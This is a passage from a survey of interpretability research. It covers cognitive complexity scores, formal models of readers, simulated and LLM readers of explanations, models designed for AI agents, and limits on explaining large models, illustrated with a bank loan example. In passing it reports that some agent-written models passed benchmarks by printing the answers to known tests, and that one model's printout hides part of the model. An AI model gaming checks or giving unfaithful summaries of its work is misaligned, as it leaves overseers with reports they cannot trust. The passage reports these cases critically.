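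cognitive complexity = sum over all operations of e^(conditions + preceding operations + 1)

where e is about 2.72. A higher score means that the algorithm is harder to understand.

Lalor and Guo's small example is a shop that wants its total revenue from a list of prices and quantities. A person who knows addition and multiplication has two operations to learn. The multiplication counts 1, and the addition counts 2 because it depends on the multiplication. The score is e + e², or 10.1. A person who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, has only one operation to learn and a score of e, or 2.7. Each extra condition raises every count by 1:

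| Task | Score for someone who knows addition and multiplication | Score for someone who also knows the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Revenue from items priced above $10 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Revenue from items priced above $10 that sold more than 100 units | 74.7 | 20.1 |

Lalor and Guo also compared two algorithms that predict how a person will rate a film. They based their two levels of expertise on the contents of an American high school equivalency test and a mathematics test for graduate school applicants. An algorithm that combines average ratings scored 172 at both levels. One that finds people with similar tastes scored 360 at the lower level and 259 at the higher. Most people would expect this order, but no readers took part in the comparison. Lalor and Guo regard the absence of readers as an advantage, since a computer can produce the score easily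 and the theory also explains why one algorithm is harder to understand than another.

The theory doesn't determine the exact formula, though. Lalor and Guo chose an exponential because they expect difficulty to rise faster than the number of interacting elements, and they say that other curves could replace it. Even the choice of base can reverse a ranking. With base e, seven operations with a count of 1 score 19.0 in total, and one operation with a count of 3 scores 20.1. With base 2, the seven operations score 14 and the single one scores 8. Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, based on what people with a high school education know. The regulators would first need experiments to choose both the curve and the maximum.

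The score also ignores how long the list is. A thousand extra items make more work for a computer, but Lalor and Guo reason that a person just thinks of adding up "all" of them. By the same reasoning, a linear credit model with 50,000 attributes has the same score as one with five. This makes sense for a reader who only wants to learn the procedure, because "multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results" describes both models, but not for an officer who has to check a decision. The score also rises with the number of elements without setting a working-memory limit, such as four or seven, beyond which a reader can't cope.

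### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero and colleagues make the reader part of the mathematical problem. In their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, the aim of training is to find the function f with the smallest error among those interpretable to a "target entity" h. This entity can be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system.

The theory is a template. Its user states premises about what h needs to understand a model, then uses them to derive conditions the model must meet. Different premises lead to different theories of interpretability, just as different postulates lead to different geometries.

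Barbiero and colleagues work out the theory for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to give each concept a meaning, and limited time or computing power. For example, the user might rate an object 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", then multiply these to get 0.27 for "small and round". The vocabulary allows descriptions of any length, but the user can't process all of them.

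They give three premises for such a user. In the table, z is an input, z′ is the same input after some change, and c(z) is the model's list of concept scores.

| Premise | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept alignment: the model uses each concept as the reader does | If the reader's score for a concept is higher for z′ than for z, so is the model's | Enlarging an apple must raise the model's score for "size" |
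| Concept-prediction dependency: the output depends only on shared concepts | If c(z′) = c(z), then f(z′) = f(z) | Turning an apple upside down doesn't make it less round, so it must not change the output |
| Hypothesis space alignment: the model combines concepts only in ways the reader can reason about | Tf = f for every transformation T in a set chosen for the reader | A reader who can handle only straight-line relationships can use f(c) = c but not f(c) = c² |

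Concept alignment depends on the order of the scores, not their exact values. Suppose a loan officer rates two applicants' debt burdens at 0.50 and 0.60. A model that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 meets the condition because it keeps the order, while a model that gives them 0.56 and 0.54 fails because it reverses the order, even though its scores are closer to the officer's. Barbiero and colleagues used pictures with increasing amounts of red to test three models that process both images and text. The models often ranked the pictures wrongly, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of two pictures. A reader who sees "red" in an explanation from such a model can't assume it matches what they would call red.

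The dependency condition would help the bank's refused applicant. If the shared concepts are income, debts and home ownership, two applicants who match on all three must receive the same score. A hidden deduction for zip code would break this condition. To measure violations, Barbiero and colleagues compare the directions of small input changes that affect the output with the directions that affect the concepts. The result is 0 if the concepts account for every change in the output and 1 if they account for none.

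They applied this measure to the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 writes before answering. The violation was above 0.8, which suggests that a person reading the reasoning would miss most of what determined the output.

The condition on combinations of concepts can require a model to stay unchanged when the value at each point is replaced by the average of the values at equal distances on either side. Only a linear model meets this requirement. For f(c) = 2c, the values at c = 2 and c = 4 are 4 and 8, and their average, 6, equals f(3). For f(c) = c², the values at the same points are 4 and 16, and their average is 10, but f(3) is 9. Barbiero and colleagues use other transformations to describe functions that ignore a particular concept, or that stay constant within regions whose boundaries the user sets, much as a decision tree does.

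Developers can encourage a model to meet all three conditions by adding a complexity penalty for violations to its training error, or they can build the conditions into its structure. Barbiero and colleagues found that penalties worked only approximately and only near the training data, while structural restrictions held everywhere.

### Keeping accuracy by adding a residual

A model restricted to the reader's concepts may be much less accurate. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories with 623 concepts. The version that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, where higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting the next word.

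They recovered most of the loss by adding a residual, a second part that can use information outside the concepts. They trained it so that it couldn't affect what the concept part learned. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models.

This conclusion seems too strong. The residual's contribution can change while the shared concepts stay the same, so the complete model can break the dependency condition even if its concept part meets it. If the bank used such a model, an officer could see how much income and debt contributed to a score but not why the residual then lowered it by 40 points. The design is still useful because the officer can see which part of the score the concepts explain.

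### Does the third premise measure a human limit?

The theory represents the user's limited computing power through its condition on combinations of concepts. Barbiero and colleagues cite earlier work, including Miller's 1956 paper, for the general point that human capacity is limited, and use linear functions as their main example of allowed transformations. They don't derive the set of allowed transformations from experiments on people. The label h marks the set as belonging to a particular reader, but someone else has to specify which transformations it contains.

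Filling in the premise with linear functions doesn't limit the number of concepts. The premise is meant to exclude rules with a thousand conditions, but a weighted sum of a thousand concepts is linear and would pass. In their language models, the score of each possible next token (a word or part of one) is a weighted sum of up to 623 concepts. With 2,000 possible tokens, that makes up to 1.2 million weights. They count these models as satisfying the premise because the sums are linear.

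Some of their other examples are even less restrictive. One is that the function be even, meaning it has the same value at c and −c. Adding any function g, however complicated, to its mirror image gives an even function, g(c) + g(−c), so a function can meet this condition and still be far too complicated to follow.

Linearity captures one source of difficulty, because it rules out interactions between concepts. But to limit the number of concepts as well, the developer would have to make the model ignore all but K of them, and somebody would again have to choose K. Barbiero and colleagues ran into this problem with Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 labelled concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which they consider too many for a person to inspect directly. They then kept only the 16 most active concepts, which made the predictions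 worse. They describe this as a feasibility check and didn't test whether people can follow 16 concepts.

The third premise therefore leaves the human limit as a parameter, which Barbiero and colleagues largely accept. They argue that once the premises are fixed, researchers can use mathematics or measurement to check whether a model satisfies them, without a user study. But the choice of premises depends on the user, and they recommend studies with people for making it.

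This division of labour is sensible, and it would let a bank replace the parameter with a measurement. The bank could give officers weighted sums of 4, 8, 12 and 16 concepts, with ten minutes for each file, and find the largest sum whose score they predict correctly 95% of the time. Until someone runs such a test, "interpretable for loan officers" means only that a model meets conditions its developers set on the officers' behalf.

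### Explanations trained on a listener

The bounded formal user is a written description of a reader. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network to act as the reader. They pair an existing image classifier with two networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker receives the classifier's internal representation of an image and produces a short list of claims, such as "the bird has a striped wing", each marked true or false. The listener, which acts as the reader, receives only the claims and guesses the classifier's output, so this is a forward simulation test.

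The researchers rank possible explanations of each image by

score = fidelity + α × listener's probability for the classifier's output

Fidelity is the share of claims that are correct, except that a correct claim that something is absent earns 0.4 of a point. An explanation's score is its fidelity plus α times the probability that the listener gives the classifier's answer. In their experiments α is 0.2. Suppose one explanation of a bird lists six features that it has, all of them common, and the listener's probability is 5%. Its score is 1 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 1.01. Another lists five features that the bird has and one that it correctly says is absent, and the listener's probability is 70%. Its score is 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 1.04, so it ranks higher. If α were 0, the listener's probability would not count, and the list of common features would rank higher.

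The speaker then learns to produce higher-ranked explanations, the listener learns from the new explanations, and the process repeats. After this training, with 200 bird species and six claims per explanation, the listener recovered the classifier's output 53% of the time, compared with 13% when fidelity was the speaker's only criterion. With chest X-rays, two possible outputs and four claims per explanation, it recovered the output 99% of the time, compared with 85%.

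Teneggi and colleagues also adapted explanations to different audiences. For the X-rays, they simulated a doctor who prefers medical terms and a patient who prefers everyday language. The simulated listener became less confident when an explanation's vocabulary didn't match its preference. The speaker learned to match each preference without making the listener less accurate. But the simulated patient is only a preference for certain words, and doesn't represent what patients know about lungs or how much they can remember after a consultation. No real patients took part.

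In a test with birds, forty people read explanations without seeing the pictures and chose among five species. They did better overall with explanations tailored to a listener, particularly those trained to favour the head, colours and patterns. However, the researchers chose species that the network listeners had identified especially well, so the benefit may be smaller for other birds.

Another weakness, unrelated to the listener, is that fidelity here means that the claims are true of the image, not that the classifier relied on them. Suppose a bank used this method to write to an applicant it had refused. The letter could make true statements about her debts, and she could correctly guess from them that she had been refused, even though the model had based its decision on her zip code. The letter would have high fidelity in this sense but low faithfulness. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge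 the difference and suggest that future versions could favour concepts that have a statistically significant effect on the classifier's predictions.

### Knowledge, memory, time and purpose

The five proposals differ in which facts about the reader they make explicit:

| Proposal | Knowledge | Memory | Time | Purpose | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability Fact Sheets | Described in words | No separate entry | No entry for the reader's time | Described in words | The authors know their audience |
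| TIP | The functions the target can represent | Only if the chosen class limits size | Not included | The choice of task, cases and error measure | Information that helps a simple algorithm also helps a person |
| Cognitive complexity score | A list of familiar operations | Elements per operation, with no maximum | Not included | Learning how the algorithm works | Difficulty follows the chosen curve |
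| Standard Interpretable Model | A vocabulary and its meanings | A set of manageable functions, which someone must supply | Mentioned as a limit, but without a value | Left open | The chosen functions suit the reader |
| Listener-trained explanations | Learned from examples and preferences | A cap on the number of claims | Not included | Guessing the classifier's output | The network resembles the person |

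Knowledge gets the most attention, which fits the evidence that familiar concepts matter more than length. Memory appears, if at all, mostly as a maximum that the designer chooses. Time is the most surprising omission, because it is the easiest of the four to state. The bank knows its officers have ten minutes per file. Time also affects accuracy: in Lage and colleagues' pilot studies, people made far more mistakes when they were hurried.

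In the more formal proposals, the assumptions about readers are precise enough to test, but no more likely to be true. For the bank, a plain entry such as "loan officers with a year's experience, ten minutes per file, explanation on screen, to decide whether to overrule the score" would be more informative than a value of δ for a linear model. Researchers would also know from it whom to recruit and what to ask them to do.

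## Can a program stand in for the human reader?

To test an explanation on loan officers, a bank has to recruit and pay them, and do so again whenever the explanation changes. A program could take the same test in minutes, but what the bank could learn from its score depends on the program. Researchers build cognitive models to share particular human limits, such as forgetting. Large language models (LLMs) are easier to use as substitutes because they can read almost any text, but they don't forget or tire as people do. Sometimes an AI model is itself the intended reader. If the bank has an AI system audit its loan model, that system needs an explanation it can use, whether or not a person could use it.

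### CoXAM: a simulated reader that forgets

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents CoXAM, a cognitive model that simulates a person using one of two common forms of explanation. A weights explanation is a weighted sum of the attributes, and the sign of the total gives the output. A rules explanation is a small decision tree.

The researchers began by interviewing 24 undergraduates, who thought aloud while they used both forms to understand a model that sorts wines or mushrooms into two types. The students did forward simulation, in which they predicted the output, and counterfactual simulation, in which they changed one attribute to reverse it. They used seven strategies:

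| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiply and add approximately |
| Forward | Weights | Ignore the exact numbers and judge which way each attribute pushes, and how hard |
| Forward | Rules | Follow the tree from the top |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculate how far one attribute must move to reverse the total |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Estimate that change by feel |
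| Counterfactual | Rules | Move an attribute past one of the tree's thresholds |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

CoXAM stores what its simulated reader has seen as separate items in memory. Each item has an activation, which rises with use and fades with time:

activation = ln(sum of 1/√(time since each use)) − mismatches + noise

Mismatches are differences between the item and what the reader is trying to recall. The formula comes from ACT-R, an established theory of human cognition. Suppose the reader used the weight for alcohol once, 100 seconds ago. Without mismatches or noise, its activation is ln(0.1), or −2.3. If the reader also used it 25 and 4 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the activation is −0.2. The reader recalls an item only if its activation exceeds a retrieval threshold. With a threshold of −1, they would recall the weight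 in the second case but not in the first.

This memory has no fixed number of slots, such as four or seven. Long explanations are hard to remember because the reader uses each part less often. Trees are also harder to remember because each question requires the reader to recall an attribute, a threshold and where the answer leads, while a weight is a single item. A path with three questions takes ten successful recalls, including the output at the end. If each recall succeeds 90% of the time, the reader completes the path only 35% of the time. A reader who forgets one of six weights, however, can still add up the other five.

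CoXAM then estimates how clear the evidence is. For weights, it divides the absolute value of the total by the sum of the absolute values of the contributions. Contributions of 5, 4 and −1 give 8/10, or 0.8, while 5, −4 and 1 give 0.2. The clearer the evidence, the faster and more reliably the simulated reader answers. CoXAM also allows one second for each item read and two seconds for each calculation, and makes 5% of answers random to represent lapses.

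Finally, CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing expected success against time:

value = probability of success − cost per second × seconds

Suppose judging by feel succeeds 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following the tree succeeds 72% of the time and takes 9. If each second subtracts 0.01 from a strategy's value, the values are 0.64 and 0.63, so the reader judges by feel. If each second subtracts 0.02, they are 0.53 and 0.54, so the reader follows the tree. A small neural network learns from experience which strategy is likely to have the highest value. This lets CoXAM represent a hurried reader without assuming that hurry simply adds errors.

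### Rules are harder to remember than weights

To test CoXAM, Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people online, not counting another 300 who failed a comprehension check, and collected 27,600 trials, about 80 per person. Some participants received rules, some weights, and some a mixture. Half of the conditions used small explanations, with a tree of depth two or weights for three attributes. The other half used a tree of depth three or weights for all six attributes. Each explanation agreed with the AI model on 90% of the cases.

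Participants with rules predicted the model's output for mushrooms correctly 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree, but 63.9% of the time from memory. For wine, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9%. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference to participants with weights. From memory, they got 72.3% right on wine, more than participants with rules. But with the explanation visible, they got only 65.6% right on mushrooms, 13 points below participants with rules.

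So the better form of explanation depends on the data as well as on whether the reader has to remember the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because its attributes were less linearly related to the output. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Explanation size had no significant effect overall, which is another reason to doubt that a cap on features measures difficulty well, at least below about six features.

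Counterfactual simulation was harder. On wine, people with weights reversed the output 43.6% of the time and people with rules 26.8%. A possible reason, according to the fitted CoXAM model, is that people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of these trials, which is fast but often fails. Nobody observed them doing this in the large study, but several students described it in interviews.

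### How closely CoXAM matches people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM separately to each person by adjusting the retrieval threshold, the penalty for time and the noise in decisions. They compared it with simpler baselines, such as a reader who applies the tree perfectly except for random lapses, partly by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the answers the person chose.

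For 40 forward predictions, CoXAM's average score ranged from 18.9 to 21.5 across the conditions, while the baselines scored between 21.7 and 37.0 (lower is better). Several baselines did worse than a model that treated every answer as a coin toss, which would score 27.7. A score of 20 means that CoXAM typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 61%, which is better than guessing but far from predicting what an individual will say.

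The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises a model for each setting that researchers adjust to fit the data. CoXAM had the lowest BIC in every condition except mushrooms with rules, where the near-perfect tree reader scored 47.1 and CoXAM scored 52.5. CoXAM's scores ranged from 48.8 to 54.1, and coin tossing would score 55.5, so CoXAM's advantage over coin tossing was sometimes small.

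CoXAM matched group averages much better. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy typically differed from people's by 1.8 percentage points in forward simulation and 5.5 points in counterfactual simulation. But its settings came from the same people whose averages it reproduced, so predicting results for a new group or a new kind of explanation would be a harder test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose using CoXAM to find likely problems before a study, but say researchers still need real users to confirm them.

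### CoAX: attending to a few attributes

The same team's other cognitive model, presented in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), adds selective attention. *CoAX* studied explanations that score how much each attribute contributed to a single output. Some showed only each attribute's importance. Others also showed its direction, such as whether high alcohol counted for or against a label.

CoAX's simulated reader remembers past cases rather than weights or rules. To predict a new output, it recalls earlier cases, favouring recent and similar ones, and chooses the most common label among them. It often compares only a few attributes. For example, a reader who looks at only two attributes might judge a new wine similar to an old one because both are high in alcohol and sulphates, without noticing that their acidity differs. CoAX based this on interviews with 20 students, who ignored some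 attributes even though there were only five.

In the main study of 335 people, everyone who saw directions appeared to use the same sensible strategy of adding up the evidence on each side. People who saw only importance varied more. Depending on the data, ignoring the explanation was the strategy that best fit 22% to 35% of their sessions. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to treat the importance scores as the attributes' values. A bank should therefore write "your zip code lowered your score by 35 points" rather than "your zip code was an important factor", even though both mention the same number of attributes.

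CoAX assigned higher probability to people's answers than the machine learning baselines did. But for explanations with directions, two of the baselines had better (lower) BIC scores, at 21.3 and 22.3 against CoAX's 25.7. Coin tossing would score about 25.0. Each fit covered only 18 answers, which is too little data to justify several settings per person. The number of attributes a simulated reader attended to had no consistent effect on its accuracy, so CoAX doesn't yet help a designer decide how many to show.

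### Language models as substitutes for people

CoXAM and CoAX work with short tables of attributes, so they can't read the bank's letter to an applicant. An LLM can read the letter, and researchers can tell it to answer as an applicant would.

An LLM can answer like a person without having a person's limits. Centaur, a model trained on over 10 million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks, predicted people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that it models behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more specifically that the amount of text Centaur can take in at once has no limit comparable to the three or four items people can hold in mind, and that nothing in that text fades or interferes with anything else. Centaur may be a good guide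 to how people choose in familiar experiments, but we can't assume that it would struggle with the same parts of an explanation as a person would.

Other evidence is also discouraging. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o, an older LLM, prompted to act as a participant. The model showed hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which LLMs reproduced classic psychological effects but showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", answering more accurately than people do. This would be a serious flaw in a test of explanations, because a reader who is too capable makes a difficult explanation look clear.

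*UnexpectedParrots* proposes a more modest use. It generates 50 imaginary participants and examines their reasoning to see whether different groups understand a survey question the same way. A bank could use a similar method to find an ambiguous phrase in a letter before showing it to real applicants.

### How researchers score an LLM simulator

An LLM simulator is an LLM that takes a person's place in a simulatability test. Researchers usually score an explanation by how much it raises the simulator's accuracy, as in the utility score of Barez and colleagues.

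In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the simulator. It read a passage, a question about it and another model's answer, then predicted how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows the gains for 1,204 question pairs with Llama-3-8B as the other model.

| Explanation of Llama's first answer | Gain (percentage points) |
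|---|---|
| Llama's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 |
| Llama's justification after answering | 3.2 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by another LLM | 1.7 |
| The most influential word or part of a word | −0.3 |

Most of the 24-point gain at the top seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama. When Hong and Roth gave the simulator Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points. Information such as whether the passage contains an answer at all would help predict any competent model.

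Explanations can also help an LLM much more than they help people. In their earlier study, Hong and Roth tested two LLMs as well as the 28 volunteers. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose by only two points, while the weaker LLM gained about 31 points on average and the stronger one about 15. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers saw explanations from only one model, and the LLMs could decline to infer an answer, which left them more room to improve. But a bank that relied on the LLM results could badly overestimate how much an explanation would help its customers. The stronger LLM gained less because it already predicted well without explanations, so the measured value of an explanation may fall each time researchers adopt a better simulator.

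### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated why explanations sometimes make so little difference to an LLM simulator. They used classifiers that sort texts, for example by a person's occupation or the emotion expressed. The simulator read a description of the task, usually with examples of the classifier's outputs and an explanation, then predicted how the classifier would label new texts. The researchers chose the new texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

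Simulators given only the task description and the label names scored above 70% on several data sets. To score that high, they had to agree with at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even though they were given none of its outputs. This is possible because different models often misclassify the same texts in the same way. For example, both the classifier and the simulator might label a surgeon's biography "physician" if it mostly describes hospital rounds.

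Explanations brought small gains for three of the four simulators tested, and the fourth showed a different pattern. The content of an explanation did not always affect the result. In one comparison, the simulator had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained "dentist" mainly with a list of academic words that counted against the label, and another with a list that included "Dentistry" and "teeth" and counted for it. The simulator averaged 71.2% with either method.

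Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and adjust their answers only slightly in response to the explanation. This is supported by the finding that explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

These results don't establish that simulators ignore explanations. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations. But larger models also know more about most tasks and may need the explanation even less. People who already know the task can also predict the model's answer without using the explanation, so tests with either people or simulators need cases in which the model being explained does something a sensible reader wouldn't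 expect.

Hiding the labels' names prevents the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing those names. If the simulator must choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", it has to infer what the classes are from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately useless explanation, which associated Class 0 with the concept "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet this type of explanation beat every real method they tested.

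In the bank's case, an explanation that conveyed only "Class 0 is refusal" would let an LLM guess that applicants with heavy debts belong to Class 0. Those guesses could be correct because of general information about lending in the LLM's training data, so they wouldn't show that the explanation described the bank's model. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a useless explanation in every test of this kind to measure how much of a score comes from leaked class names. They also recommend using several simulators, choosing unfamiliar tasks and including more of the classifier's mistakes.

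### Labels for a network's internal features

Mechanistic interpretability depends on LLM readers because a large network has too many internal features for people to examine. Typically, an LLM reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a label such as "mentions of dental qualifications". Researchers can score the label by giving it to an LLM that hasn't seen the activations and asking it to predict how strongly the feature responds to other passages. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced a method of this kind. It amounts to forward simulation for one part of a network, with an LLM both writing and reading the label.

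Using LLMs to write and score labels makes it practical to label a million features, but a good score means the label works for the LLM. A vague label may still score well if the scoring model fills in the gaps with the same associations as the model that wrote it. A person with different associations might predict something else. A label that is clear to a specialist could also score badly if the scoring model misinterprets it.

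Fluent labels aren't necessarily more informative, even to an LLM. Poché and colleagues compared LLM-written labels with plain lists of the words most associated with each concept. The lists led to significantly better predictions in five of six kinds of prompt. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that having an LLM reword the evidence helped little. In both cases, the LLM may have made the sentence smoother by dropping details that the simulator needed. People might still prefer the sentence, but neither study tested whether it would help them more.

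A person can't read a million labels but can check a random sample. A specialist who spent five minutes on each of 400 labels would need about 33 hours and could estimate the share of bad labels to within about five percentage points. This check wouldn't find a rare label that was dangerously wrong, but it would show whether the automatic scores agree with a human reader's judgement.

### Models designed for AI readers

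Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that AI agents will do more and more data analysis, but that the available tools produce charts and summaries for people. They therefore set out to design models that agents can read. Because the goal is for an LLM to understand the model, the objection that LLMs differ from people doesn't apply to the test itself.

The researchers used coding agents to write and revise models for predicting numbers from tables of data. After each revision, a program measured how accurately the new model predicted on 65 data sets, and how well GPT-4o could read it. GPT-4o saw only the text that the fitted model printed, such as

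y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

It then answered questions such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97). The 200 tests covered predictions, the importance of each input, the effects of changes, and which input would produce a given output. The coding agents could use 43 of them while they worked, and the researchers held back the other 157.

| Model | Accuracy rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Held-out tests passed |
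|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a standard neural network | 0.16 | 17% |
| The most readable standard models, linear regression and a small tree | 0.60 to 0.82 | 66% to 69% |
| HingeEBM, a new model | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, a new model | 0.36 | 80% |

The new models came close to the neural network's accuracy while being at least as readable to GPT-4o as linear regression. Some other new models did much better on the 43 tests than on the rest. The researchers inspected these models and found that many printed the answers to the known tests.

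Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four AI agents working on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 data sets. Each data set comes with a research question and an expert's analysis for comparison. GPT-4o graded the agents' work from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Score with standard tools | Score with the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
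| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Recommending existing packages of interpretable models to the agents in the same words had little effect, so the recommendation alone doesn't explain the gains. The strongest agent gained least, partly because it had little room to improve. The benefit may therefore shrink as agents get better at reading ordinary tools.

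### Can a person read what an AI can read?

Singh and colleagues didn't test their models on people, and they say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for humans. There are some reasons to expect the two to overlap. The coding agents made models readable largely by limiting their size, for instance with shallow trees, a few features or rounded coefficients. One of the ten selected models was a tree with four leaves. GPT-4o also had trouble with some things that people find hard. On the development tests, it answered correctly for 90% of the models when asked for a basic prediction, 24% when 12 inputs all affected the output, and 25% when it had to find an input that would produce a target output.

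An LLM reads a model as printed text, but people often do better with a picture. An explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, passed only 49% of the held-out tests, though curves from such a model helped Abdul and colleagues' participants answer questions about changes. Conversely, some of the new models print as long tables of thresholds to four decimal places. GPT-4o can pick out the right row, but a loan officer would probably find a chart easier.

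Readability also varies between LLMs. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the reader, the two sets of model scores were strongly correlated (0.83), but the explainable boosting machine's score on the development tests fell to almost zero. GPT-5.4 was more likely to decline to answer when the printout lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. Anyone who claims that a model is readable therefore has to specify the reader, whether it is a person or an LLM. Claims about LLM readers may also go out of date quickly, because a later LLM could follow a model that is too large for current ones, while people's limits stay about the same.

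The more serious problem is that some printouts are unfaithful. HingeEBM fits a simple model, then adds a second, more complicated one to correct its errors, but prints only the simple part. It also turns bends in the simple part into straight lines. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the effect of x₂ is 1.5 per unit when x₂ is positive and 0.3 otherwise. HingeEBM printed

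y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

If x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, this equation gives −3.2. The real relationship gives −0.6, and the complete model should be close to that if it has learned the data well. A reader who trusted the equation would do the arithmetic correctly and still be badly wrong about the model's output. The model is also mislabeled in the printout as a ridge regression, which is a different method.

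HingeEBM could pass 71% of the tests anyway because they use small artificial problems, many of which leave little for the hidden part to correct. The hidden part may matter more on real data, such as the 65 benchmark data sets behind the accuracy ranks. The printed summary may therefore be highly readable without being as accurate as the complete model. Eight of the ten selected models combine a predictor with a separately designed display, though not all of them hide as much as HingeEBM. A person who checked only the printed equation wouldn't notice that it differs from the complete model either. Someone has to run the complete model and compare its outputs with the printout, preferably on the data the bank will use it for.

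### Speed and the loss of a human check

The main argument for AI readers is scale. Singh and colleagues' experiments used about 38,000 test questions. At 30 seconds each, a person would need nearly 320 hours to answer them, and would be tired and practised by the end. Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid their 340 participants about £2,400 to compare a few explanations on two data sets. Nobody could repeat such a study for each of the 467 models that the coding agents produced. Without AI readers, researchers would probably count features or nodes instead, which is an even weaker measure of whether anyone understands a model.

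An AI reader can also examine more of a model than a human auditor has time for. It could compare how the bank treats millions of pairs of applicants. If it finds a fault that people would have missed, applicants benefit even though none of them could have followed the search.

But people must then rely on the AI reader. Suppose an AI system studies the loan model and tells the auditor that the model treats all neighbourhoods fairly. The auditor can understand this account but still has to trust that it is true. Having a second AI system check the first helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, three simulators from different developers agreed on about 85% of their predictions, and simulators shared many of the classifiers' errors. If the bank's model treats a poor zip code as a natural sign of risk, an AI reader trained on similar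 material may not flag this as a problem.

The loss is smaller if the AI reader has to support its claims with evidence that people can check. For example, it might report that two applicants with identical finances but different zip codes receive scores of 580 and 615. Finding such a pair could take a long search, but the auditor needs only a minute to run the bank's model on both. A claim that zip code never affects any score is much harder to check, because a single missed pair would make it false. The auditor then has to trust the search or ask for a model simple enough to inspect.

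## What if no person can take in a faithful explanation?

For some tasks, there may be no model that is both simple enough to inspect and good enough to use. The tasks that large language models perform seem to be examples. Anyone who downloads an open model receives its code and its weights, which are the numbers it learned during training. The code and weights determine everything the model does, so they are a completely faithful explanation of it, but they are far too long for a person to read.

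Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give figures for a small model with 7 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, it contains 56 billion bits. People read about 238 words a minute, the average word has 4.6 characters, and a basic character takes 7 bits to store. In a year of reading without a break, a person would get through

238 × 4.6 × 7 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 4.03 billion bits

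Taking in the weights would therefore take 13.9 years without a break, or nearly 42 years at eight hours a day. Memorising them is even less realistic. Suzuki and Wang cite a record of 70,000 digits for reciting pi, which is at most 233,000 bits, and the weights contain about 240,000 times as many.

These figures rule out only the full list of weights as an explanation. A much shorter one might exist. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) describes the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained separately. Suzuki and Wang needed a theorem to argue that no short and complete explanation exists.

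### A lower bound on complete explanations

The theorem connects how well an AI system performs, how long its explanation is and how complex its task is:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is an input, Y is the right output for it, and E is an average over the cases that the system will face.

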